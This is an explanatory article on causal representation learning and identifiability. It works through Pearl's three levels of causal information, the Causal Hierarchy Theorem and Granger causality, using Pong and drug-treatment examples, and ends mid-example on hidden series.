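# Learning causal structure from time series with and without interventions: what each level of Pearl's hierarchy permits for representation learning

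## Background: causal models, hidden variables and what it means to recover them

In causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to find the variables that drive a system, and the cause-and-effect relations among them, from high-dimensional recordings such as video. The field draws on the older subjects of causal inference and statistical models with hidden variables, such as factor analysis. Much of the work concerns time series, because they preserve the order of events and may include moments when someone disturbed the system.

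A simple example is the version of the video game Pong that *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) introduced to test learning methods. A ball crosses the screen, and a paddle on each side moves up and down to meet it. Six variables produce each 32-by-32-pixel frame: the ball's horizontal position, vertical position and direction of travel, the heights of the two paddles, and the score. The learner receives the pixels but not the values of these variables. Normally each paddle takes a small step towards the ball's height in the previous frame. In roughly two thirds of the steps, though, the program intervenes on one variable other than the score, for instance by putting the ball at a random height or sending a paddle up or down at random. Someone who sees a paddle drift away from the ball might suspect an intervention, but the pixels do not label it.

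### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term. In the notation of Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, the equation for variable *j* is

X_j = f_j(parents of X_j, U_j),

where the parents are the direct causes and U_j is the noise. The standard version takes the noise terms to be independent of one another. This rules out a hidden common cause, an unrecorded variable that influences two or more of the others and makes them correlate. The causal graph is a drawing of the same model, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the standard version the arrows never form a loop.

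Take only the height of the ball, B, and the height of one paddle, P, both measured from the middle of the screen, and ignore time for the moment:

B = U_B
P = 0.8 B + U_P

The graph is B → P. Suppose the noise terms U_B and U_P have mean zero and variances 1 and 0.36, respectively. Then B and P each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

An intervention is a change from outside to the mechanism that sets a variable. A perfect intervention cuts the variable off from all its usual causes. Applied to the paddle, it replaces the second equation with P = V, where V is a constant or a random number unrelated to the ball. The arrow from ball to paddle disappears, and with a random V the correlation drops to zero. The ball's equation stays the same. A perfect intervention that sets the ball to B = 2 leaves the paddle's equation unchanged, so the paddle's average height becomes 1.6. Intervening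 on one variable leaves the mechanisms of the others intact, a property that Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, call modularity, or the principle of independent mechanisms.

A soft intervention changes how a variable responds to its causes but need not remove their influence. If the paddle becomes sluggish, so that its equation is now P = 0.3 B + U_P, the arrow from B to P remains, but their correlation falls to about 0.45.

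Authors use different terms for interventions. Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, use "hard" for interventions that set a constant and "imperfect" for those that preserve the dependence on the original causes. Lippe and colleagues use "soft" for any change of mechanism, with perfect interventions as a special case. In their Pong game, putting the ball at a random height is a perfect intervention because the new height does not depend on the old one. An intervention on a paddle reverses its step half of the time, which removes the ball's influence. This intervention is soft but not perfect, because the paddle's new position still depends on its previous one.

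### Adding time

To describe a process, the model needs a copy of every variable at every time step. The result is a dynamic Bayesian network. A version with two variables might be

B(t) = 0.9 B(t−1) + U_B(t)
P(t) = 0.5 P(t−1) + 0.5 B(t−1) + U_P(t)

Each variable depends on its own past, and the paddle also depends on the ball's past. All three arrows are lagged, meaning that they run from one step to a later one. Lagged arrows can represent feedback without forming a loop. In the real game, where the paddle also deflects the ball, the ball at one step moves the paddle at a later step, which deflects the ball later still. An arrow doesn't have to matter at every step; the paddle's height affects the ball only when the two collide.

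A common assumption is that the network is first-order Markov, meaning that no arrow reaches back more than one step. Older values then matter only through the values at the previous step. Whether this holds depends on the choice of variables. For example, a ball's last position does not determine where it goes next, because it could have been travelling in either direction. If the direction of travel is also included as a variable, one step back is enough.

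A network is stationary if its arrows and mechanisms are the same at every step. Magliacane (2026), in the lecture *Causal Representation Learning*, also calls this "time invariance", which is less ambiguous because statisticians often call a process stationary when the distribution of its *values* stays constant. Assuming time invariance lets a learner treat the 100,000 steps of the Pong recording as repeated samples of one mechanism. An intervention at step *t* then replaces one variable's equation for that step only.

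*CITRIS* also assumes that all effects are lagged. Other models allow within-step effects, where one variable affects another at the same time step. These are hard to avoid when the camera is slow. If the paddle reacts to the ball in a tenth of a second and the camera takes one frame per second, cause and effect appear in the same frame.

### Hidden variables and the mixing function

So far the equations have treated the ball and the paddle as if someone had measured them. In a video they are hidden variables, also called latent variables, and the learner has only the pixels. The unknown function that turns the hidden variables into the recorded data is the mixing function:

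x = f(z),

where z is the list of hidden variables and x is the frame. In Pong, f is the rendering program. In a laboratory it would be the optics of the camera together with everything in front of it.

Most theorems place conditions on f. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) requires f to be smooth, with a smooth inverse on the set of possible recordings. Two different states of the system must therefore never produce the same recording. This condition fails when a ball passes behind an opaque object. It also fails for a still picture of Pong, which does not show the ball's direction. Lippe and colleagues avoid the Pong problem by encoding the direction in a fourth image channel. Their mixing function also takes in noise that affects the picture but is unrelated to the causal variables.

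Causal discovery looks for the causal graph among variables that are already measured. One of Ni's examples is the work of Sachs and colleagues (2005), who combined measurements of proteins in single cells with molecular perturbations to work out which proteins signal to which. Causal representation learning, as Magliacane divides it, must first learn the causal variables and then the graph among them. Running causal discovery directly on the pixels would not help, because a pixel is a poor candidate for a cause. As the ball moves, the same pixel shows the ball in one frame and the background in the next. Moran and Aragam argue similarly that when a set of genes rises and falls together, it can be more useful to treat the set as one causal variable and look for arrows between such sets.

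### What "identifiable" means

Something is identifiable if the distribution of the data, together with the stated assumptions, determines it. Ni gives an exact definition. Let 𝓜 be the collection of models that the assumptions allow, let P_M be the distribution of observed data under model M, and let τ(M) be the thing of interest, such as the graph. At the true model M₀, the target τ is identified if

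{τ(M) : M in 𝓜 and P_M = P_M₀} = {τ(M₀)}.

In words: list every allowed model that fits the data distribution perfectly, and check whether they all agree on the target.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) describes a coin that lands heads if a hidden number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can determine μ and σ separately. For example, a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 6. But if the assumptions fix σ at 1, the tosses determine μ.

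Without that extra assumption, the tosses still determine μ and σ up to a common positive factor. Most results about hidden variables have this form. *Identifying through Flows for Recovering Latent Representations* (2019) gives a general definition, in which a model is identifiable up to a given equivalence if any two sets of parameters that produce the same data distribution are equivalent in that sense. An identifiability claim is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the remaining ambiguity.

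A learner cannot tell from a video whether the game's author listed the left paddle first or second, or measured height in pixels or centimetres, but these ambiguities are harmless. Ambiguities that mix one variable with another do matter. Yao and colleagues sort the usual cases into four grades. In the table, L and R are the true heights of the left and right paddles, and the last column gives a pair of numbers that a learner might end up with instead.

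| Grade | What the data determine | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The group of variables as a whole, up to any smooth invertible function of the group | L + R³ and R |
| Block-affine | The group as a whole, up to an invertible linear mixture and a shift | L + R and L − R |
| Element-wise | Each variable separately, in unknown order and on an unknown, possibly curved scale | R + R³ and L + L³ |
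| Affine | Each variable separately, up to order, unit and zero point | 3R + 1 and −2L |

Affine identifiability implies the two grades above it in the table. Neither of those implies the other, but each implies block identifiability. Block identifiability lets a learner separate the paddles from the ball, but it does not guarantee that the learner can move the left paddle alone, since either learned number may depend on both paddles.

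Stronger assumptions allow the hidden variables to be recovered more precisely. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) proves that the remaining ambiguity is the set of re-codings of the hidden variables that are compatible with both the assumed class of mixing functions and the assumed class of distributions. If we assume only that the mixing is linear, every invertible linear re-coding is possible. If we also assume that the hidden variables are independent and non-Gaussian, only changes of order and scale remain.

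### Variables and arrows are separate matters

Recovering the variables does not settle the arrows. Return to the ball and paddle without time, and suppose that the noise is Gaussian and that the learner has recovered both heights exactly. The model B → P given earlier has a rival in which the arrow points the other way:

P = W_P, with variance 1
B = 0.8 P + W_B, where W_B has variance 0.36

In both models, the heights are Gaussian with mean zero, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, so their joint distribution is the same. But if someone lifts the ball to 2, the paddle's average height rises to 1.6 in the original model and stays at zero in the rival. Other assumptions can make the causal direction identifiable from the distribution alone. For example, Ni explains that in a linear model with independent non-Gaussian noise, the two directions produce different distributions.

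The causal graph can also be recovered to different degrees. The data may determine the full graph, or only its Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Yao and colleagues note that under soft interventions that leave the old causes in place, a learner can generally recover only which variables are upstream of which, and cannot distinguish direct causes from indirect ones.

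A learner can also recover the causal graph without fully separating the hidden variables. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a learner can recover the complete graph while each hidden variable remains mixed with certain of its parents. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, assume element-wise identifiability before they turn to the graph.

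### Unlimited data and real data

Identifiability concerns the data distribution itself, which a learner would know exactly only with unlimited data. A larger sample brings the estimate closer to that distribution, but no sample, algorithm or neural network can separate two models that share it. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) makes the general point that no data-driven procedure can distinguish two parameterizations with the same distribution. For the same reason, a program that generates perfectly realistic video of Pong may have internal variables that correspond to nothing in the game.

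A proof of identifiability shows that the distribution determines the answer, but not how much data a learner needs to find it. Ni separates the questions of what the distribution identifies, how to estimate it, how to compute the estimate, and how uncertain the result is. In causal representation learning, the first is much better understood than the others. Even for linear mixing, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) knew of only one earlier work with error bounds when they wrote *Beyond identifiability*. The error in that earlier work shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it requires sixteen times as much data.

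Researchers often sort identifiability results by Judea Pearl's three levels of causal information: observation, intervention and counterfactual. At any level, we can ask which hidden variables a recording of a changing system determines, and up to what ambiguity. We can also ask which causal arrows between those variables it determines.

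## The three levels of causal information and the theorem that separates them

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished three levels of causal information. The observational level (level 1) covers what someone can learn by watching a system, the interventional level (level 2) covers what would happen if someone changed it, and the counterfactual level (level 3) covers what would have happened in a particular case if things had gone differently. *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the levels exactly and proves that each level almost always contains information that the levels below it do not determine.

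### Three families of probabilities from one model

The definitions start from a structural causal model. Let u stand for one complete setting of the model's noise terms. In a medical example, u would contain everything outside the model that affects a particular patient. Given u, the equations determine every variable. Write Y(u) for the resulting value of Y, and Y_x(u) for the value that Y would take, with the same u, if a perfect intervention set X to the constant x. The three levels are then:

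Level 1: P(Y = y) is the total probability of all u with Y(u) = y.

Level 2: P(Y_x = y) is the total probability of all u with Y_x(u) = y.

At level 3, P(Y_x = y, …, Z_w = z) is the total probability of the values of u for which Y_x(u) = y, …, and Z_w(u) = z all hold.

The level 2 probability is often written P(Y = y | do(X = x)). A level 3 probability can combine the outcomes of incompatible interventions, such as treating and not treating the same patient. Level 1 is the special case of level 2 with no intervention, and level 2 is the special case of level 3 with only one intervention at a time, so the higher levels always determine the lower ones. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates the upper two levels with a driver's questions. "Will my vehicle avoid an accident if I brake hard?" is a level 2 question, and "Was it the hard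 brake that prevented the accident?" is a level 3 question.

The noise terms in these definitions need not be independent. Several equations may share one, so the definitions also cover systems with hidden common causes.

### The treatment example

Bareinboim and colleagues work through a model of a drug for a serious disease. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance that nobody records. Of the resistant patients, 95% develop hypertension; patients without resistance never do. Doctors prescribe the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of patients without it. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. The model gives the following numbers for 10,000 patients.

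| | Treated | Treated and survived | Untreated | Untreated and survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 2,150 | 2,150 | 350 | 245 |
| Not resistant | 750 | 0 | 6,750 | 2,025 |

At level 1, the drug looks good. About 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones, a difference of 0.42 (the chapter gives 0.43, apparently a rounding error).

At level 2, the drug looks bad. If a health official gave it to everyone, only the resistant quarter would survive, a survival rate of 0.25. If nobody received it, the survival rate would be 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40. The records are misleading because doctors give the drug mostly to patients with hypertension, all of whom are resistant.

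Level 3 concerns groups of patients whose outcome is already known. Of the 4,830 untreated patients who died, 105 (about 2%) were resistant and would have lived with the drug. Of the 2,270 untreated patients who survived, about 89% would have died with it. So the doctors were mostly right to withhold the drug from these two groups. No experiment could measure the 2% figure directly, because nobody can go back and treat a patient who has died.

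### Collapse and the Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Two models agree at a level if every statement at that level about the observed variables has the same truth value in both. A higher level *collapses* into a lower one, relative to a true model M*, if every model with the same observed variables that agrees with M* at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. A researcher could then derive the higher-level facts from any model that fits the lower-level facts.

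Collapse does happen in special cases. Let U be a fair coin flip, and let

X = U, Y = X.

An experimenter who sets X to 1 always gets Y = 1, and one who sets X to 0 always gets Y = 0. Any model that matches these results must therefore make Y copy X for every value of the noise. The only other quantity needed to compute counterfactuals is the frequency of X, which is observed. All matching models therefore agree on the counterfactuals, and level 3 collapses into level 2. Level 2 still does not collapse into level 1, because a model with X = U and Y = U, and no arrow between X and Y, gives the same observations, but setting X in that model has no effect on Y.

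According to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, such collapses almost never occur. The theorem covers models without causal loops that have finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values. The proof represents each model by the list of its level 3 probabilities, which is a point in a cube with one dimension per entry, so models with the same level 3 probabilities share a point. The points at which any level collapses into a lower one have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area in a square. If a model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the points that represent models, the chance of a collapse is zero. "Almost all models" means all models outside this measure-zero set, so exceptions such as the coin example are consistent with the theorem.

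The theorem has a corollary: "To answer questions at Layer i, one needs knowledge at Layer i or higher." Here "Layer" means level, and "knowledge" includes assumptions as well as data.

### Why the levels separate

Level 2 *never* collapses into level 1, which is a stronger result than "almost never." When the observed variables depend on one another, a rival model can attribute all the dependence to hidden common causes. In the treatment example, the noise terms in the rival model directly determine whether each patient survives. The drug has no effect, but each patient's outcome is the same as before, so the model generates exactly the same records. In the rival model, 44.2% of patients survive whatever the official does, whereas in the original, the official's choice moves the rate between 25% and 40%.

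When the variables are independent, the rival model instead contains an effect that doesn't show up in observational data. Let U₁ and U₂ be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. Let X = 1 when the coins match and X = 0 otherwise. Let Y = U₁, except that Y is also 1 if X = 1, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. Without intervention the exception never applies, because X is 0 whenever the coins differ, so X and Y look like independent fair coin flips. But setting X to 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 from 1/2 to 3/4.

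Separating levels 2 and 3 requires two models that agree on every experiment but disagree on a counterfactual. In the first model, a pill has no effect on anyone, and half of the patients would survive with or without it while the other half would die either way. In the second, half of the patients survive only if they take the pill, and the other half survive only if they don't. Both models predict that half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients will survive a randomised trial. But a patient who took the pill and died would have died anyway in the first model, and would have survived without the pill in the second.

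*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) describes models between these extremes. A share ε of patients survives only with treatment, an equal share survives only without it, and the rest divide equally between those who always survive and those who always die. Every ε between 0 and 1/2 gives the same experimental results. The general proof adjusts an arbitrary model in a similar way, by swapping two possible responses with a small probability. For almost all models, this can be done without changing any level 2 probability.

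Ibeling and Icard also prove a version of the theorem that replaces volume with statistical testing. They call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a sequence of tests, one for each sample size, whose chance of accepting the hypothesis never exceeds a fixed bound when it is false and approaches one as the sample grows when it is true. For example, the hypothesis that two variables are dependent is verifiable. But the cases where level 3 collapses into level 2 form a meager set, which is a countable union of sets, each so thin that any open region contains a smaller open region that avoids it. No part of this meager set is verifiable, even for a researcher who can sample every conceivable experiment at every step. So experiments cannot verify any assumption strong enough to justify drawing arbitrary counterfactual conclusions from them.

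This version also allows infinitely many variables, as in a time series with no last step, provided that no single complete history has positive probability. Knowing the time order of the variables does not close either gap by itself, but it can when combined with other assumptions.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem compares models that share a given set of observed variables. In Pong, these could be the heights of the ball and paddles, if someone had measured them, or the pixels, if they are treated as causal variables. Because the observed variables are the same in every model compared, the theorem does not help identify which hidden variables produce the pixels.

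The theorem also places no restriction on the mechanisms, whereas researchers usually assume much more about them. In the class of linear models with independent non-Gaussian noise, mentioned earlier, observation alone is enough to learn every model, as Ibeling and Icard note. Such classes can have zero volume in the space of all models without being rare in practice, because natural and engineered mechanisms are not drawn at random from that space. For example, level 3 collapses into level 2 in any fully deterministic model, and people build deterministic machines on purpose.

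The theorem is also limited to whole levels. If level 2 does not collapse into level 1, at least one interventional question cannot be answered from observational data, but others may be. The definitions also use perfect interventions, which set a variable to a known constant. Bareinboim and colleagues note that the framework accommodates softer interventions, though researchers dispute whether interventions inside a running time series fit the three levels.

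### How far models that fit the same observations can differ

With no assumptions about mechanisms, observations still give bounds on the effect of an intervention. Ibeling and Icard use inequalities that hold in every model:

P(X = x, Y = y) ≤ P(Y_x = y) ≤ P(X = x, Y = y) + P(X ≠ x).

In the treatment example, 21.5% of all patients received the drug and survived, and they would also survive if everyone received it. The 71% who went untreated might all have lived or all have died if treated, so the survival rate under universal treatment lies between 21.5% and 92.5%. By the same reasoning, the rate with no treatment lies between 22.7% and 51.7%. The records are compatible with a drug that lowers survival by 30 percentage points and with one that raises it by 70. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, the range of possible effects is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, however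 many patients the records cover.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, measured a similar gap in image classifiers. Each image shows three handwritten digits: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. A pointer below 5 selects the left digit, and any other pointer selects the right one. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is at least 5. In the training images, ink colour followed size, with large digits close to red and small ones close to green, so a rule based on shape and a rule based on colour gave the same label to every image.

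Networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with the shape rule on 26% of the edits, because they had learned the colour rule. In another run, one digit in ten had a random colour, and the disagreement fell to 3%. The problem was thus that certain combinations of shape and colour never occurred in the data. In the treatment example, every combination of hypertension and treatment occurs, and the problem is instead that resistance is not recorded.

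Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error of any learner that only observes. Suppose that two models fit the data equally well but disagree on 40% of the interventions under consideration. Whatever the learner guesses, it will be wrong on at least 20% of the interventions for at least one of the models. In general, the worst-case error is at least half of the largest disagreement between models that fit the data. More observational data does not remove this error if the models disagree about situations that never arise without intervention. The bound compares answers for one fixed setting of the noise, so it applies to particular cases rather than population averages.

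They address this by running an intervention for which the remaining candidate models predict different outcomes, discarding those that predict the wrong one, and repeating until no permitted intervention can distinguish the remaining models. In an audit of image networks with simple internal structures, this took an average of 13.6 edits per image. The guarantee holds only if the true model was among the initial candidates.

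### Data, assumptions and questions

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result. Much of causal inference consists of adding assumptions that make a higher-level question answerable from lower-level data. The treatment example is a case in point. Suppose that a researcher has only the patient records but knows the causal graph. In particular, the researcher knows that nothing except hypertension affects both the doctors' decision and survival in a way that would bias the comparison. The researcher can then compare treated and untreated patients within each group:

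| | Share of patients | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| No hypertension | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

Averaging each column over the whole population gives the effect of the intervention, by the back-door adjustment formula:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z),

where Z is hypertension. For treatment the result is 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 = 0.25, and for no treatment it is 0.2375 × 0.7 + 0.7625 × 0.307 = 0.40. These are exactly the level 2 answers, although the data are all from level 1. The rest of the information comes from the graph. The records cannot confirm the graph, because the rival model in which the drug does nothing produces the same records.

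An assumption about level 1 alone would not have been enough, for the same reason that the joint distribution of ball and paddle did not determine the direction of the arrow between them. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with three variables. The chain X → Z → Y and the reversed chain Y → Z → X both imply that X and Y are independent given Z, so this independence does not determine whether setting X would affect Y.

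The level of the data, the level of the assumptions and the level of the question can therefore all differ. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, treat them as three separate inputs to any causal inference. Some combinations are:

| Problem | Data | Assumption | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a drug, from patient records | Level 1 | The causal graph (level 2) | Level 2 |
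| Effect of a drug, from a randomised trial | Level 2 | None about the mechanisms | Level 2 |
| Whether the pill would have saved a given patient, from a trial | Level 2 | The pill harms nobody (level 3) | Level 3 |
| Direction of an arrow, from passive measurements | Level 1 | Linear equations, independent non-Gaussian noise | Level 2 |

In the pill example, the assumption that the pill harms nobody implies that ε is zero, which determines every counterfactual. A trial could refute this assumption, for instance if more patients died with the pill than without it, but Ibeling and Icard's result implies that no trial could verify it.

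Calling a learning method "observational" is thus ambiguous. It may mean that the method uses data recorded without interventions, or that it can be used only to answer questions about what someone would observe. A method that is observational in the first sense can still recover causal arrows if its assumptions are strong enough.

### Objections to the upper levels

Some critics doubt that the upper levels are meaningful or useful. The statistician Philip Dawid objected to level 3 in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000). Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so data cannot test a claim about how the two outcomes are related. The pill that does nothing and the pill that reverses everyone's fate differ only in that relationship. Bareinboim and colleagues cite *The Why of the World* (2019), an essay by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, as an example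 of scepticism about level 2.

Their reply to both is that anyone who accepts that a structural causal model describes a system has already accepted all three levels, because the model assigns a value to every probability at each level, whether or not anyone can find out what the model is. This shows that the probabilities are well defined within a model, but it gives a critic no reason to accept the model. The theorem even supports part of Dawid's case, since it shows that experiments almost never determine all the counterfactual facts.

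Yang and Bareinboim respond more specifically to the worry about testing, arguing that experiments can estimate some level 3 probabilities. In a procedure called counterfactual randomisation, the experimenter records which treatment a person was about to take and then assigns one at random. The experimenter can then learn, for example, how people who would naturally go untreated fare when they receive the drug. In the treatment example, 4.9% of these people would survive with the drug, compared with 32% without it.

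Such information can improve decisions. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine patients who choose between a human doctor and an AI system. About 94% would survive if everyone went to the doctor, and about 89% if everyone went to the AI. But patients inclined towards the doctor would survive more often with the AI (85%) than with the doctor (80%), and patients inclined towards the AI would survive more often with the doctor (98%) than with the AI (90%). Giving all patients the option they were not inclined to choose would raise survival to 95%.

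No randomised experiment can sample other level 3 probabilities, such as the probability that a patient would survive with a treatment and die without it. The same is true of the 2% of untreated patients who died but would have lived with the drug. Even a perfect trial that recorded hypertension, combined with the patient records, would show only that this share lies between 1.5% and 3.8%, because the data do not determine how many of the patients who would survive with the drug would also survive without it.

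Yang and Bareinboim therefore define two classes of graphical model between levels 2 and 3, whose assumptions concern only probabilities that experiments can sample. Models higher in their ordering can answer more questions but make assumptions that are harder to refute. Dawid's objection applies most strongly to conclusions that depend on the joint distribution of one person's outcomes under different treatments, and much less to the level 3 probabilities that counterfactual randomisation can measure.

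## What time order adds when the variables are measured

Take two measured variables, X and Y, with no record of when anyone measured them. Both are Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. At least three models fit these facts perfectly:

| Model | Equations | Mean of Y after setting X to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Y = 0.5 X + noise of variance 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | X = 0.5 Y + noise of variance 0.75 | 0 |
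| Hidden common cause U of variance 0.5 | X = U + noise, Y = U + noise, both noises of variance 0.5 | 0 |

X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same conditional independences (here, none). The chapter *Time Series* of *Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) starts from a simple test that also covers larger graphs. Two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is a pattern X → Z ← Y in which no arrow connects X and Y. It can be detected in data because X and Y can be independent but become dependent once Z is known.

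Suppose X is measured at noon and Y at one o'clock. Y cannot have caused X, which rules out the second model. The model with a hidden common cause is still possible, and it predicts a different effect of setting X than the first model does. Time order therefore helps determine the direction of an arrow, but not whether the arrow exists.

### Granger causality

The mathematician Norbert Wiener suggested testing whether the past of one signal improves the prediction of another, and the economist Clive Granger turned the idea into a formal definition in 1969. In the version that Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, gives, series X Granger-causes series Y if

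var(Y(t) − best prediction from the past of all series) < var(Y(t) − best prediction from the past of all series except X).

Both sides of the comparison include Y's past, so information already in Y's past does not count as X's contribution. A stricter version uses conditional independence instead of variances. Under it, X does *not* Granger-cause Y if Y(t) is independent of X's past, given the past of all the other series, including Y.

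The usual model is a vector autoregression, in which each series is a weighted sum of past values of all the series, plus noise. In this model, X Granger-causes Y if at least one past value of X has a nonzero weight in the equation for Y. In the ball and paddle example from the first section, the ball's height depends only on its own previous value, with weight 0.9, while the paddle's height depends on the previous heights of both, each with weight 0.5. The ball therefore Granger-causes the paddle, but not the reverse. With real data, an analyst fits the equation for the paddle's height with and without the ball's past heights and uses an F-test to check whether including them reduces the error by more than chance would.

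This definition concerns the distribution of the recorded series, which is level 1 information, and does not involve interventions. Whether a Granger arrow is also a causal arrow depends on further assumptions.

### From a passive recording to the effects of interventions

Under the following premises, a passive recording of unlimited length determines the causal graph:

1. No effect comes before its cause.
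2. There are no hidden common causes. This premise is called causal sufficiency.
3. There are no within-step effects.
4. The distribution satisfies the Markov condition (it has every conditional independence that the graph implies) and faithfulness (it has no others).
5. The mechanisms stay the same over time and reach back only a limited number of steps.

Under premise 4, the conditional independences in the data reliably indicate which pairs of variables have an arrow between them. By premises 1 and 3, each arrow connects variables at two different times and points to the later one, so the pairs determine the graph. *Time Series* states as a theorem that, without within-step effects, Markov equivalent graphs over time are identical.

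A second theorem in the chapter is that, under these premises, X has an arrow to Y at some lag if and only if X Granger-causes Y in the stricter sense. For a system of two series, faithfulness can be replaced by the condition that every combination of values has positive density, which excludes deterministic relationships.

The effects of interventions follow from the graph. Everything that influences both X(t) and the later values of Y is in the recorded history, so we can compare moments that have the same history but different values of X(t):

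P(Y(t+1) | do(X(t) = x), history) = P(Y(t+1) | X(t) = x, history).

Here the history includes the values of the other series at time t. Averaging over histories gives the overall effect. This is the back-door adjustment of the previous section, with the history in place of hypertension.

In the ball and paddle model, the paddle's expected height depends on whether we see the ball at height 1 or put it there. When the ball happens to be at 1, the paddle's average height one step later is about 0.91. Part of this height comes from the past, because a ball that is high now was probably high before and has already drawn the paddle upwards. If someone puts the ball at 1 at a random moment, the paddle's average height one step later is 0.5, the ball's weight in the autoregression. After two steps it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.7, since the paddle keeps half of its displacement and the ball is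 still at 0.9 on average. If someone holds the ball at 1 permanently, the paddle settles at 1. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) derives such long-run effects for stable vector autoregressions in general by converting the autoregressions into structural causal models of the system at equilibrium.

A less detailed graph, the summary graph, is sometimes enough. It has one node per series and an arrow from X to Y if X affects Y at any lag. *Identifiability of total effects from abstractions of time series causal graphs* (2023) credits Michael Eichler and Vanessa Didelez with showing that the total effect of one variable on another is identifiable from the summary graph if no variable affects another within the same time step.

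None of this contradicts the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because the premises add causal assumptions that go beyond the level 1 data. The time stamps are data, but the assumption that changing a later variable leaves earlier ones unchanged is about interventions. Premises 2 and 3 rule out certain mechanisms, and premise 4 connects the causal graph to the distribution. Only part of premise 5 can be checked from observational data, since visible drift in the distribution shows that something has changed.

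### Hidden common causes

Let U be a hidden series of independent random shocks, and let

X(t) = U(t) + noise
Y(t) = U(t−1) + noise,

where U and both noises are Gaussian with variance 1. Each shock reaches X immediately and Y one step later. X and Y each have variance 2, and the covariance of X(t−1) and Y(t) is 1, so the best prediction of Y(t) is 0.5 X(t−1). Using X reduces the variance of the prediction error from 2 to 1.5. Y's past is no help in predicting X. By Granger's criterion, then, X causes Y and Y does not cause X. But setting X to any value does nothing to Y.

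No test on the same two series would reveal the mistake. In another model, X does cause Y. X(t) is independent Gaussian noise of variance 2, and Y(t) = 0.5 X(t−1) + Gaussian noise of variance 1.5. This model has the same variances and covariances at every lag as the previous one, and because both models are Gaussian, they give the recorded series exactly the same distribution. However, setting X to 1 raises the next value of Y by 0.5 on average in this model and has no effect on Y in the previous one.

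*Time Series* reports a real case of this kind. The price of milk drives the prices of both butter and cheese, but cheese takes longer to make, so its price responds later. If the analysis leaves out milk, butter prices appear to cause cheese prices. In Elvira's medical example, breathing influences both heart rate and blood pressure, and analyzing a recording without it can produce an arrow between the other two. A shared trend can also produce a spurious arrow between otherwise unrelated series.

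A hidden variable in the middle of a chain is less harmful. If X affects a hidden M, which affects Y, Granger analysis produces an arrow from X to Y. Elvira points out that the causal effect is real, and the only error is to read the arrow as direct.

### When a Granger arrow licenses a claim about interventions

In *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, Eichler and Didelez (2012) work out which causal conclusions can still be drawn when some relevant series are hidden. They first define an intervention at time t. It must not depend on earlier values or affect the other variables at the same time step, and it must influence the future only through the values at time t and before. These conditions must hold in the full system, which includes every relevant series, recorded or not.

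If the analysis covers the full system, a missing Granger arrow from X to Y means that setting X has no effect on Y at the next step. If there is also no chain of arrows from X to Y, setting X has no effect on Y at any later step either. Eichler and Didelez describe an arrow that is present as only "potentially causal". To establish that a potential cause is an actual one, they check whether the recorded series block every route by which something other than the intervention could connect X to later values of Y.

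One of their examples has three recorded series and a hidden series Z of independent shocks:

X₁(t) = α₁ Z(t−2) + β₁₂ X₂(t−1) + noise
X₂(t) = α₂ Z(t−1) + β₂₃ X₃(t−1) + noise
X₃(t) = β₃₂ X₂(t−1) + noise

Put both α's at 1, and β₁₂ and β₂₃ at 0.5. Using their formula, the best prediction of X₁(t) from the recorded past is

1.0 X₂(t−1) − 0.25 X₃(t−2).

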